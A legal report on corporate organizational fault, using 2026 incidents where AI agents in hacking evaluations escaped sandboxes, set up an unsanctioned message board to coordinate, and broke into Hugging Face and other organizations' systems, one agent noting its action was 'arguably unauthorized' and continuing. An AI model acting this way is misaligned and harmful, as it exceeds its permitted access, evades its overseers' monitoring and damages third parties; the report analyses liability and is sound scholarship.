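# Organizational fault liability for harms caused by autonomous AI agents

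## How the law blames a company, and why AI agents fall outside it

Under organizational fault liability, a company is liable for being organized in a way that allowed or failed to prevent a harm or offence. A prosecutor who relies on it need not show that any manager wanted the harm. The case depends on how the company ran itself, including who checked the work, who could stop it and where warnings went. Legislators have mostly used the idea against bribery, tax evasion and fraud. In 2026 it became relevant to AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out many steps toward a goal without a person approving each one. That summer, agents belonging to two leading AI developers broke into other organizations' computers during tests without anyone telling them to.

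### Act, guilty mind and attribution

Most serious offences require both an act and a guilty mind. A diner who leaves a restaurant with someone else's coat has performed the act of theft, but she is not guilty of theft if she honestly believed the coat was hers. The guilty mind has several grades, of which intention and knowledge are the most serious. Recklessness means consciously running an unjustified risk, and negligence, the least serious, means failing to take the care a reasonable person would. The grade required depends on the offence.

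A company has no body or mind of its own, so before a court can convict one, it needs a rule of attribution, which settles whose acts and thoughts count as the company's. Nobody can put a company in prison, but Slabe (2026) argues in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* that a conviction still punishes people, because shareholders lose money and officers lose their reputations. A court can also put a convicted company on probation and order it to build a compliance program under supervision, which an award of damages would not do.

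Four rules cover most of the ways the law blames a company, and one example can show how much they differ. A haulage company's driver empties a tanker of chemical waste into a river because the licensed disposal plant is far away and charges a fee.

Under **respondeat superior** (Latin for "let the master answer"), the broad American rule, an employer is responsible for what employees do within their work and for the employer's benefit. The driver was doing his job, though badly, and he saved his employer the fee, so the company is guilty too. It is guilty even though its staff manual forbade dumping, because, as Slabe points out, the quality of a company's precautions has no bearing on guilt under this rule.

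**The identification doctrine** is the narrow English rule that a company is guilty only if a sufficiently senior person in it is guilty. The company is guilty of the dumping if its operations director ordered it, but if the driver acted alone, only he is guilty. English law recently extended the rule to cover senior managers acting within their authority, but a driver is still far too junior to count. The rule benefits large companies because their directors are rarely involved in work like driving a tanker.

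**Strict liability** does not require proof of a guilty mind. A prosecutor only has to prove that the company's waste reached the river, even if the company was careful. American courts accept this for crimes mainly where the penalties are modest, and Slabe notes that the Supreme Court has largely confined it to regulatory crimes and offences against public welfare. Courts accept it more readily in tort, the part of civil law that compensates victims. For example, the keeper of a wild animal must pay for the harm it does, even if the cage was well built.

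**Organizational fault** still requires blame, but bases it on how the company was run. Suppose the company paid its drivers by the load, left them no time to reach the disposal plant, and never compared the plant's receipts with the loads that went out. Although nobody in the office wanted a driver to poison a river, the company is at fault because it ran its business in a way that made this likely. A competitor that checked the receipts and disciplined offenders might escape conviction even if one of its drivers did the same thing. Countries have written this idea into statute in different ways.

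If an AI agent replaces the driver, scheduling the tankers and controlling their valves, it might open a valve at the river because that is the quickest way to empty the tank. No employee would then have committed a crime that a court could attribute to the company under respondeat superior, and no director would have committed one either. According to an article that Mondaq carried in November 2025, corporate guilt in American law "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees", and an AI has no intentions for a court to find. Slabe adds that an AI is not an employee, "much less a senior manager".

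The haulage company would still be strictly liable, because the waste is in the river. The gap in the law is therefore limited to offences that depend on somebody's state of mind, such as hacking.

### What happened at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into it. OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), summarizes a longer technical report released the same day, 26 August.

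OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, using a test called ExploitGym in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those may be impossible. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to keep them off the internet. OpenAI wanted to see the models' full ability, so it left off the filters that stop its public models from doing dangerous cyber work. Most of the trouble came from agents running on a research model that the company never meant to release.

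Agents that were stuck on hard tasks escaped their sandboxes and reached the internet. They also found a way to leave one another messages, which OpenAI had not enabled for these tests, and used it to share discoveries and divide up the work. From 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's servers to look for material to help them pass the test. They ran code on dozens of machines, took full control of one, and stole some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Slabe cites an independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, which found that around 1,200 agents used the message board and around 700 took part in the attack. None of this improved their scores. Many of the agents had found the hidden answer days earlier and kept going because they misjudged how OpenAI would grade them.

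Hugging Face was the main victim, but the agents also went on to gain administrator rights over one of OpenAI's research clusters. In late-July updates to its first public notice, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. It found no effect on its own customers' data.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and made it public on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July. The next day its investigators connected the two events, and on 21 July the company announced that the intruders were its models.

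The two companies then dealt with the matter between themselves. Hugging Face had contacted law enforcement when it first saw the suspicious activity, according to Above the Law, but it did not go to court. It investigated jointly with OpenAI, and OpenAI gave it access to a program that provides its models' cyber capabilities to selected defenders. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, also asked OpenAI to publish the agents' full records and to commit $100 million worth of computing power to help the Hugging Face community build cyber defences, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. Slabe thinks it is rational for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry to prefer partnership to a lawsuit. He also warns that outsiders cannot tell whether Hugging Face recovered its losses privately.

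### The missing intent

Based on OpenAI's own description, the law firm Mishcon de Reya concluded that the main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, would probably have covered these acts if a person had committed them. The firm considered its application uncertain because no individual operator directed the activity. The statute's offences depend on what somebody meant or knew. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) lists the main ones: intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and obtaining information from it, accessing one with intent to defraud, and knowingly sending code that intentionally causes damage.

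According to OpenAI, no employee carried out the break-in or chose Hugging Face as a target. Staff had set agents to work on test problems in what they believed was a sealed environment, and the break-in had been public for four days by the time anyone connected the agents to it. OpenAI describes the episode as evidence that agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed".

The agents' own logs contain the closest thing to a guilty mind in the record. One agent wrote "This is arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning, then weighed the goal of solving the task. Other agents declined to join in. A criminal court can do little with these logs, because an AI system is not a legal person and no settled rule attributes its reasoning to the company, though some scholars want one.

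The people involved may not all have been as innocent as OpenAI's account suggests. Cohen and colleagues, who defend companies in such cases, think prosecutors could use a part of the statute that mentions recklessness. Someone who runs a highly capable hacking model with its safeguards off, and leaves it even a restricted connection to the outside, has arguably disregarded a known risk. But the provision applies to a person who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and thereby "recklessly causes damage". The access must be intentional even if the damage is only reckless, and no one at OpenAI seems to have intended any access to Hugging Face.

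The precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite do not quite cover an AI agent that leaves a test and finds its own target. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him, but he had released it onto the network on purpose. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), the carmaker itself had sent the software update that allegedly harmed its customers' cars. When Cohen and colleagues wrote in August 2026, no court had decided how to measure intent when an agent chooses its own target. On 5 August, a federal appeals court considered a related case and found Amazon unlikely to succeed in a hacking claim over AI agents run by the company Perplexity. However, those agents were acting for human users, as Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*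 notes.

### Anthropic's test models

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, to review the records of its own hacking tests. On 30 July it announced that Claude models had entered the production systems of three outside organizations. Cohen and colleagues report that two of the three had noticed nothing. Anthropic attributed the incidents to a misconfiguration in which some test environments had a live internet connection even though the models had been told there was none.

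By 9 September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case. In its review that month, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, it blamed the models' behaviour as well as the faulty set-up. It judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. Meta made a similar disclosure about its own models in August.

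Intent is even harder to find in Anthropic's case than in OpenAI's. OpenAI's staff chose to run their models without the usual safeguards, but Anthropic's staff appear to have believed that their models could not reach a real company's computers.

### Why both look like failures of organization

The two companies' accounts describe something closer to the office that never compared the receipts, and nobody in either account resembles the driver at the river.

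As early as late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the improvised message board and saw forbidden internet access. The people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not learn the significance of this. They repaired the damaged system, wiping the message board as a side effect, and the hacking tests resumed. Within days the agents had rebuilt the board and were back on the internet. The company already had monitors that checked a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It used them on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests.

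OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had in place by August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate deserves some caution, because OpenAI had by then used hindsight from its investigation to improve its monitoring. A later experiment is stronger evidence that the company could have reduced the danger. Running the models with the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT service could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold, but OpenAI had not extended these safeguards to its own laboratory. Delangue told Fortune (2026) that constant monitoring of agents' logs "sounds like 101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI's repairs also suggest that it could have done more, since they include clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and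 who can stop a run.

Anthropic's failure was simpler. The models were told in one part of the set-up that they were offline, but another part connected them to the internet, and no check caught the contradiction. The company's own transcripts contained the evidence, but no one looked for it until a competitor's public embarrassment prompted a search.

One objection to this reading is that better management would have changed little if no precaution could have contained the agents. OpenAI's agents escaped through previously unknown software flaws, and security experts told Fortune that such events will probably continue because nobody can predict an advanced system's every move. The objection may hold for the first escape, but it is less convincing for the weeks that followed, when there were signs and some of OpenAI's own people had seen them. It is harder to say whether the safeguards were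 reasonable by the standards of the time.

### The legal follow-up

Public authorities have so far relied on laws that do not require them to show that a hacker had a guilty mind. In August 2026 Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, and 14 other state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI asking it to preserve documents about the attack, as PBS reported. They also demanded that OpenAI stop the tests that had led to the hacking until it could show that it could control them. On 24 August Marshall issued a subpoena. According to the Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), he is investigating whether the company broke the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer-protection laws. These laws address a computer intrusion only indirectly, but the announcement's complaint about missing oversight and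 safeguards amounts to an accusation that OpenAI was badly organized.

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, directs the Attorney General to prioritize hacking cases against anyone who "utilizes AI" to access a computer illegally. The phrase implies that a person is using the AI to break in, so the order does not resolve the problem of intent.

A New York non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), filed the first private suit on 29 September. It sued OpenAI in a California state court under the state's unfair-competition law, alleging among other things a breach of California's anti-hacking statute. Hugging Face is not a party. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LASST wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from unauthorized access to computers, and is not seeking damages.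 LASST bases its right to sue on the staff time and money it had to divert to dealing with the hack. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

LASST relies partly on AB 316, a recent California law that prevents a defendant from escaping liability by arguing that its AI caused the harm on its own. But the law does not establish a guilty mind where an offence requires one, which may be why LASST goes further and alleges that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", which means deliberately avoiding finding out (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). If LASST can prove that, perhaps with the help of what the internal team saw in May, the Hugging Face case becomes a fairly ordinary one with a culpable human. If it cannot, a court will have to address the question that the hacking statutes leave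 open.

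## The main legal designs that punish bad organization

Italy, Switzerland, Australia and the United Kingdom can all punish a company for being badly organized, even if its directors had no part in the offence. In some countries, a prosecutor who cannot find a guilty person behind a break-in could use this kind of law. All four laws start from a human act, but they differ on what counts as bad organization and who has to prove it.

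### Where the idea came from

In the English-speaking world, organizational fault grew out of two complaints about the older rules. Respondeat superior can convict a company that did its best. In 1972, for example, an American appeals court upheld the conviction of Hilton Hotels even though the company had told its employee not to do what he did. The identification doctrine can let a large company escape conviction, because knowledge may be divided among so many people that no senior person knows enough to be guilty.

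O'Sullivan, in *An Analysis and Critique of the Failure to Prevent Model* (2025), makes both complaints and cites the scholars who first proposed a remedy. Between 1983 and 1993, Brent Fisse, first alone and then with the criminologist John Braithwaite, argued that a company can deserve blame separately from anyone who works for it. In 1991 the American law professor Pamela Bucy proposed that a company should be guilty only if its "ethos", or settled character, had encouraged the crime.

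Italian lawyers also had a constitutional reason for basing liability on the company's own fault. Italy's constitution makes criminal responsibility personal, so a rule that simply passed a manager's guilt on to the company was open to challenge. Their answer was *colpa di organizzazione*, literally "fault of organization". In the Ministero della Giustizia's report *Relazione conclusiva e proposta di articolato* (2025), a working group of judges, professors and practising lawyers explains that the drafters of the 2001 law could have treated a manager's crime as the company's own, or made the company answer for employees it had failed to supervise. The drafters preferred to blame the company for not organizing itself against crime. The working group calls the resulting text a compromise because it still treats senior and junior offenders differently.

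### Italy: the organizational model

That text is the *Decreto legislativo 8 giugno 2001, n. 231*, or Decree 231. It makes companies liable for listed offences, including bribery, tax crime, environmental offences and negligent deaths at work. The liability is officially "administrative", but a criminal court decides each case. Università degli Studi di Bergamo's *Relazione illustrativa della proposta di riforma del d.lgs. 8 giugno 2001* traces the label to caution in the law that authorized the decree, and notes that some judgments treat the liability as criminal in substance.

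Under Article 5, a company is liable only if the offender acted in its interest or to its advantage and was either a senior person or someone working under a senior person's direction or supervision. A senior person is one who represents, directs or in practice controls the company or a self-contained unit of it. The company is not liable for people who acted purely for themselves or for outsiders. The requirement of interest or advantage fits fatal accidents badly, since a death does not benefit the employer. According to the Ministero della Giustizia group, courts generally solve this by asking whether the company gained from ignoring the precaution, for instance by saving money or working faster.

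The next step depends on the offender's rank. In the tanker example, a driver who dumps waste and saves his employer the disposal fee is a subordinate, so article 7 applies. The company is liable if poor direction or supervision made the dumping possible, and a prosecutor could cite the unchecked receipts. But the company is not liable if, before the offence, it had adopted and effectively applied an organizational model (a written system of controls) suited to preventing offences of that kind.

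If the operations director ordered the dumping, article 6 puts the company in a worse position. It escapes only if it proves four things:

- its management had adopted and effectively applied a suitable model before the offence;
- a supervisory body with independent powers had the job of monitoring the model and keeping it up to date;
- the director got round the model by fraud;
- the supervisory body did not neglect its work.

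Lawyers dispute what the fraud condition means. On one reading, the director must have deceived somebody, because good controls would have caught an open breach. The working group thought this reading could make the defence unusable, since deception is so hard to prove. In a 2022 judgment on the construction company Impregilo, Italy's highest criminal court held that a company is excused only if the senior offender broke with company policy. The defence therefore fails if a director evades the model to carry out the company's real policy.

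In their 2014 judgment on the fatal fire at ThyssenKrupp's steelworks in Turin, the top court's joint chambers moved the burden of proving bad organization back to the prosecution, so the company only has to present its own account of its controls. The decree's wording has not changed, though the working group's draft reform would change it.

Decree 231 specifies what a company's organizational model must contain. The company must identify where in its business offences could occur, set procedures for making decisions in those areas, and manage money in a way that makes offences difficult. It must also require staff to report to the supervisory body and discipline people who break the rules. Under a 2017 amendment, the model must also provide a protected channel for whistleblowers. The model counts as effectively applied only if the company checks it periodically and revises it where necessary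 after serious violations or when the business changes. An AI developer that gave its agents new tools without updating its controls would have trouble meeting the revision requirement.

Article 8 keeps the company liable even if nobody identifies the offender, or if the offender lacks the mental capacity to be criminally responsible. It leaves only limited room for cases without a culpable human, because the working group reads the unidentified-offender rule as requiring a complete offence, including its mental element.

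A fine consists of 100 to 1,000 units. Each unit is worth between €258 and €1,549, according to the copy of the decree in *Modello di organizzazione, gestione e controllo* by Kenvue, a consumer-health company. The usual maximum for one offence is therefore about €1.55 million. When one activity produces several offences, the judge can impose up to three times the fine for the most serious one. For some offences, a newer provision replaces the units with a percentage of worldwide turnover.

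The decree's other sanctions may worry a large company more. For certain offences, a court can ban the company from the relevant activity, suspend its licences or bar it from public contracts, normally for between three months and two years. These sanctions apply only if the company has offended repeatedly or made a substantial profit from the offence. If a subordinate committed the offence for profit, serious organizational failings must also have contributed. Where a ban would interrupt an essential public service or cost many jobs, the judge can instead appoint a commissioner to run the business for as long as the ban would have lasted and install a proper model. The state confiscates the profit from that period.

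### Switzerland: failing to know who did it

Article 102 of the Swiss Criminal Code, translated in Lawbrary's *Art. 102 Liability under the criminal law*, contains two rules. One, the subsidiary form, covers any felony or misdemeanour committed in the course of a company's ordinary business. It attributes the offence to the company if the company's inadequate organization makes it impossible to attribute the offence to a specific person.

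Suppose the haulage company keeps no record of who drives which tanker, and the police can prove the dumping but not which of six drivers did it. The company is then liable for the offence. If a roster and a camera identify the driver, only he is liable, even if the company paid by the load and never checked a receipt. The organizational failing here is poor traceability, so a company can protect itself by keeping good records while doing little to stop its drivers from dumping.

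The primary form is closer to the Italian approach. It covers a short list of offences: supporting a criminal or terrorist organization, financing terrorism, money laundering, and several kinds of bribery. The company is liable for these, whether or not an individual is also guilty, if it failed to take "all the reasonable organisational measures" needed to prevent the offence. Article 102 does not specify the measures and creates no separate defence for the company to prove.

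Both forms carry a fine of up to 5 million francs. Under the German text on droit-bilingue.ch, the court must weigh the seriousness of the offence and of the organizational defect, the damage done and the company's ability to pay. The article applies to companies, sole traders and most public bodies, but not to territorial authorities such as cantons.

### Australia: culture in place of a guilty mind

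Australia has the most ambitious approach of the four because it tries to find a state of mind in the company itself. Under Part 2.5 of the *Criminal Code Act 1995*, which covers companies, a company can be guilty of any offence under the Code, and a court can fine it even where the only penalty specified is prison (extract in the University of Nottingham's *Criminal responsibility of legal persons*).

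A prosecutor first needs the physical act. The Code attributes to the company whatever an employee, agent or officer does within the actual or apparent scope of the job. If the offence also requires intention, knowledge or recklessness, the prosecutor must show that the company authorized or permitted it, and section 12.3 offers four ways to do so:

- the board itself carried out, authorized or permitted the conduct;
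- a "high managerial agent" did so, meaning someone senior enough to represent the company's policy;
- the company had a culture that directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to the offence;
- the company failed to create and maintain a culture that required compliance.

The company can defeat the allegation about a high managerial agent by proving that it took due care to prevent the conduct. The two routes based on corporate culture do not require a guilty manager. The Attorney-General's Department's guide to the Code quotes the definition of corporate culture as an "attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice" in the company or in the relevant part of it, so a culture can be unwritten. For example, if a haulier's manual forbids dumping but its dispatchers joke about dumping in the river, the company has a culture that tolerates it. One relevant factor is whether the employee reasonably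 expected a senior manager to approve.

Negligence has its own rule in section 12.4. A court can find a corporation negligent even if no single employee was, by considering the conduct of any number of employees together. Allens' *What kind of individual wrongdoing could cause a corporation to be held* (2022) notes that the Code recognizes two kinds of evidence: inadequate management, control or supervision, and inadequate systems for getting relevant information to the people who need it. The second closely fits part of the Hugging Face case, because the OpenAI staff who handled the July incident did not learn the significance of what colleagues had seen in May. An Australian prosecutor could use that as evidence of negligence, but only for an offence that can be committed negligently, and hacking offences generally require more than negligence.

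The culture test has hardly worked in practice. According to O'Sullivan, no prosecutor has taken a case based on it through trial to judgment in about 25 years. He blames the vagueness of "culture" and the uncertainty about whether a bad culture, even if a court finds one, shows intention, recklessness or carelessness. The terms of reference of Australia's law reform commission (ALRC 2020) singled out the complexity of Part 2.5 and the difficulty of attributing liability under it.

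O'Sullivan prefers Systems Intentionality, a theory developed by the Australian law professor Elise Bant, under which a company's state of mind can be inferred from the systems it chooses to run. His example is the casino operator Crown, whose cashiers combined several deposits into one database entry, so the anti-money-laundering staff could not see the separate payments. The first official inquiry found that nobody had the knowledge needed for guilt, because the staff were looking for such payments but could not see them. A later royal commission examined the system itself, considered what Crown must have known to operate it, and doubted that Crown had helped money launderers by accident. Australia's High Court drew on the theory in a 2024 case about unconscionable business conduct.

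Under this theory, an AI laboratory's decision to leave a whole class of tests unmonitored would count as the company's own deliberate conduct. That would make recklessness easier to argue, but it would be far from enough to show that the company intended a break-in.

### The United Kingdom: failure to prevent

British legislators mostly avoided the problem of proving what a company knew or wanted by creating failure-to-prevent offences, which do not require that proof. If a person associated with the company commits the underlying offence, the company is guilty of failing to prevent it unless it proves that its procedures were good enough.

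Section 7 of the *Bribery Act 2010*, the model for later laws of this kind, makes it an offence for a company if a person associated with it bribes someone, intending to win or keep business or a business advantage for the company. An associated person is anyone who performs services for the company or on its behalf, which can include an agent or a subsidiary. The court looks at all the circumstances rather than the job title, but presumes that an employee is associated unless someone shows otherwise. The prosecutor must show that the person would be guilty of bribery, but need not have prosecuted that person. The company has a defence if it had "adequate procedures" designed to prevent bribery.

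The *Criminal Finances Act 2017* extended the pattern to tax evasion. In a typical case, a customer evades tax, a banker knowingly helps, and the bank fails to prevent the banker from helping. The banker must be acting as the bank's employee, agent or service provider, but need not intend to benefit the bank. A parallel offence covers foreign taxes if the conduct would be criminal both abroad and in the UK, and if either the company or the conduct has a link to the UK.

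The Act also changed the defence. A company can show that it had the procedures that were reasonable in all the circumstances, or that it was not reasonable to expect it to have any. The earlier wording, "adequate", makes it easier to argue that procedures were deficient because they failed to stop a bribe.

The newest offence, failure to prevent fraud, took effect on 1 September 2025, as the law firm Birketts notes. Section 199 of the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* applies to large organizations, defined as those meeting at least two of three conditions: turnover above £36 million, assets above £18 million, and more than 250 employees. For a parent company, the figures cover the whole group. An associated person must have committed a listed fraud offence intending to benefit, directly or indirectly, the organization or a client to whom the person provided services on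 its behalf. An organization is not liable for a fraud meant to benefit its client if the organization itself was the intended victim. The defence is the same as for tax evasion.

Ministers can add offences to the fraud list without a new Act, but only offences of dishonesty, offences similar to certain frauds already listed, and some money-laundering offences. Ordinary hacking probably does not qualify, because a person can break into a computer without being dishonest in the legal sense. Parliament would have to pass a new Act to make failing to prevent hacking an offence.

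Other governments have found the British model easier to copy than the Australian one. According to O'Sullivan, the Law Commission of England and Wales rejected the corporate culture test in 2022 and preferred failure to prevent. In 2024, Australia itself adopted a failure-to-prevent offence for foreign bribery.

### The regimes compared

| Regime | Trigger | Link to the company | Fault test | Burden of proof | Maximum sanction |
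|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, Decree 231 | Listed offence | Senior person or subordinate, acting in the company's interest or to its advantage | No suitable model effectively applied, or poor supervision | On paper, the company for senior offenders; in practice, mainly the prosecution | About €1.55 million per offence, or a share of turnover for some; bans and confiscation |
| Switzerland, subsidiary form | Any felony or misdemeanour | Committed in the company's ordinary business | Poor organization prevents anyone from identifying the offender | Prosecution | 5 million francs |
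| Switzerland, primary form | Listed offence | Committed in the company's ordinary business | Reasonable preventive measures missing | Prosecution | 5 million francs |
| Australia, Part 2.5 | Any offence under the Code | Employee, agent or officer acting within the job | Guilty board or senior manager, bad culture, or collective negligence | Prosecution, except for the due-care defence | Fine that depends on the offence |
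| UK, bribery (2010) | Bribery | Associated person intending to win business or an advantage for the company | Procedures not adequate | Company | Unlimited fine |
| UK, tax evasion (2017) | Criminal help with tax evasion | Associated person acting in that capacity | Procedures not reasonable | Company | Unlimited fine |
| UK, fraud (2023) | Listed fraud offence | Associated person intending to benefit a large organization or its client | Procedures not reasonable | Company | Unlimited fine |

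If a human employee hacked a competitor for the company's benefit, the company's legal risk would differ greatly between these countries. Italy's list has included unauthorized access to computers since 2008, so the court would examine the company's organizational model. A Swiss court could hold the company liable only if the employee couldn't be identified because of the company's bad organization. In Australia, the prosecutor would have to prove that the board or a manager was guilty, or that the company's culture tolerated hacking. The UK has no failure-to-prevent offence for hacking, so the prosecutor would have to rely on the identification doctrine.

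Most leading AI developers are American, but laws of this kind can apply to foreign companies. The *Bribery Act 2010* covers a foreign company that carries on any part of its business in the UK. Italian courts apply Decree 231 to foreign companies for offences committed in Italy, even if their home country has no such liability.

### Fault before the offence and fault in the response

Under all these tests, fault depends mainly on how the company was organized when the offence happened. In 1983, Fisse proposed a different test, which he called reactive corporate fault. A court would ask what the company did after learning of the offence, including whether it investigated, limited the damage and corrected its procedures. A company that responded badly would be at fault even if nobody could have expected it to prevent the offence.

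The Ministero della Giustizia group thinks this approach reflects distrust of companies' ability to prevent crime beforehand, since some offences look random and unforeseeable until they happen. This makes the approach attractive for AI agents, whose developers often say they cannot predict everything a model will do. The drawback is that a company could neglect prevention and still avoid blame for the first harm by responding well, even if that harm is very large.

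Legislators have generally used a company's response to an offence to adjust its punishment, rather than to decide whether it is liable. In Italy, a company that compensates the victims or puts a suitable organizational model into operation before the trial opens cuts its fine by a third to a half, and by up to two-thirds if it does both. If it does both and hands over its profit, it also escapes the bans. The working group refused to let every late model erase liability, because companies would then wait until a prosecutor caught them. In the UK, the tax and fraud defences depend on the procedures in place when the offence was committed. Later repairs can still help a company obtain a deferred prosecution agreement, under which the prosecutor suspends the charge while the company meets agreed conditions.

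The distinction between failing to prevent an offence and responding poorly to one is less clear when agents misbehave repeatedly. OpenAI's repairs in August 2026 would count only as a response to the break-in at Hugging Face. But its handling of the incident on 5 July was a response to an earlier escape, and the agents broke into Hugging Face six days later. A court could therefore treat that earlier poor response as a failure to prevent the next offence, without needing a doctrine of reactive fault.

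## The trigger: must a human have committed an offence first?

Most organizational fault laws let a prosecutor convict a company without finding a guilty manager, but they still require a predicate offence, meaning a crime that somebody committed and the company failed to prevent. In the UK, for example, an associated person must have paid a bribe, committed fraud or helped someone evade tax. Austria's statute, which Weigend describes in *Forms of Robot Liability*, covers crimes by ordinary employees if diligent managers could have prevented them or made them much harder to commit. Even in Australia, where a prosecutor can look for the guilty mind in the company's culture, an employee, agent or officer must have done the physical act.

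This requirement is rarely a problem in a bribery case, because a person paid the bribe. But an AI agent can do something that would be a crime if a person did it, even when no person involved has committed an offence. The Swiss courts have dealt with a similar situation in a case that didn't involve AI.

### The PostFinance acquittal

In February 2005, €5 million from two defrauded investors arrived in a company's account at PostFinance, the financial services arm of Swiss Post. The company's only director asked to withdraw 4.6 million francs in cash, supposedly to buy a gemstone. The employee who handled the request phoned the compliance department, where a colleague approved the payment after checking only that the account held enough money. The next day the director collected the cash at a post office in Solothurn, and the money disappeared.

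Prosecutors blamed Swiss Post's rules. Staff had to fill in a form for withdrawals above 100,000 francs and might make further inquiries afterwards, but the rules did not require checks before payment, however large the withdrawal. In 2011 a court convicted Swiss Post of money laundering under the primary form of article 102 and fined it 250,000 francs.

The Obergericht Solothurn, the appeal court, acquitted Swiss Post in its *Urteil vom 19. November 2015* (2015). Money laundering requires intent, so an employee would at least have had to accept the possibility that the money came from a crime. Prosecutors had already dropped the case against the employee who ordered the cash, because she lacked that intent, and they had never opened one against her colleague in compliance. The director was guilty of money laundering, but he was a customer, and article 102 does not make a company liable for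 its customers' crimes. Since nobody inside Swiss Post had committed an offence, the judges did not examine its organization.

The first court had relied on the wording of article 102, which makes a company liable for the listed offences whether or not any individual is punishable. The Federal Supreme Court rejected that reading in October 2016. According to the law firm Bär & Karrer's *Criminal Liability of Corporations Requires Actual Proof of an Underlying Offence* (2016), the court held that the wording only removes the need to prosecute or convict the individual. A prosecutor must still prove that at least one person in the company fulfilled every element of the offence, including the mental ones, but need not identify that person. Some scholars had wanted to let prosecutors combine one employee's act with another's knowledge, but the ruling does not allow this.

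The commentators whom the Obergericht Solothurn followed feared that without the mental element, a company would be liable merely for causing a bad result. That concern is reasonable, because banks pay out cash all day and some of it inevitably turns out to be criminal money. But requiring the mental element also benefits companies whose staff are ignorant. The less Swiss Post required its staff to ask about a withdrawal, the less likely they were to know anything incriminating. An AI developer whose staff never read the agents' logs would benefit in the same way.

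Swiss prosecutors also cannot easily infer intent from poor compliance. In September 2025 the Federal Supreme Court refused to accept that repeated breaches of anti-money-laundering duties generally imply an intent to launder money, as Garbarski reports in *Swiss Federal Supreme Court Clarifies That AMLA Breaches Do Not Per Se*. The case concerned a former banker accused of handling the proceeds of bribery.

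If a Swiss court applied the PostFinance rule to the July 2026 incident, it would probably acquit OpenAI without considering why the company had not monitored its hacking tests, even though around 700 agents took part. The subsidiary form of article 102 would not support a conviction either. It also requires a human offender, though that person need not be identified, and as far as anyone knows OpenAI had none.

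### Offenders without capacity, and humans without knowledge

Article 8 of Italy's Decree 231 looks more promising, because it keeps a company liable even if the offender lacks the mental capacity for criminal responsibility. A prosecutor might compare an AI agent to a small child, who can do serious harm without deserving punishment.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Article 5 of the decree refers to offences by "persons", and an AI agent is not one. A lack of capacity is also different from a lack of intent. Someone with a severe mental illness may intend to burn down a warehouse, even though a court would not blame him. The Swiss commentators in the PostFinance judgment made the same distinction when they accepted that a company could be liable for a blameless employee's act, provided the employee had acted with the intent or negligence the offence required.

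Article 8 may be more useful for offences that people can commit through carelessness than for those that require intent, such as hacking. Decree 231 covers negligent deaths at work, so if an AI agent in charge of a factory's machines killed a worker, a prosecutor could argue that some unidentified technician had been negligent.

A human can take part in causing the harm without committing an offence. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) examines agents that hire people through online labour platforms. One platform, RentAHuman, exists for this purpose, and in February 2026 an agent used it to seek someone to bring its user a cold Pepsi at a club in Barcelona. Suppose an agent hires a driver to empty a tanker into a river and tells him that it contains rainwater. The driver does the physical act but is innocent. Courts normally treat such a person as the instrument of whoever deceived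 him, which in this case is the AI agent.

### Deutsche Wohnen: a duty on the company itself

European data protection law does not require a human to have committed an offence first, because it places duties directly on companies. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a "controller" is whoever decides why and how to process personal data. If a controller keeps data it should have deleted, the controller itself has broken the law, and nobody has to identify which employee failed to delete it.

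The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) confirmed this in *Deutsche Wohnen SE v Staatsanwaltschaft Berlin* (2023). Deutsche Wohnen, a landlord with about 163,000 homes, kept tenants' tax, social security and health insurance records in an electronic archive. Berlin's data protection authority found in 2017 that the company could not show that it needed the records or would delete old ones. The company replied that deletion was impossible for technical and legal reasons. In 2019 the authority fined it about €14.4 million and imposed 15 much smaller fines over individual tenants' records.

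A Berlin court dismissed the case because it read German law as requiring the authority to show that one of the company's representatives had committed the breach. The CJEU ruled that national law could not impose such a condition. A controller is responsible for breaches by anyone who acts on its behalf in the course of its business, even if its management took no part in the breach and did not know about it.

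The judges also ruled out fines without fault, although the German, Estonian and Norwegian governments had argued that member states should be free to impose them. The breach must be intentional or negligent, and it is enough that the controller "could not be unaware of the infringing nature of its conduct". Deutsche Wohnen would have found it hard to claim that it was unaware after the authority inspected it in 2017.

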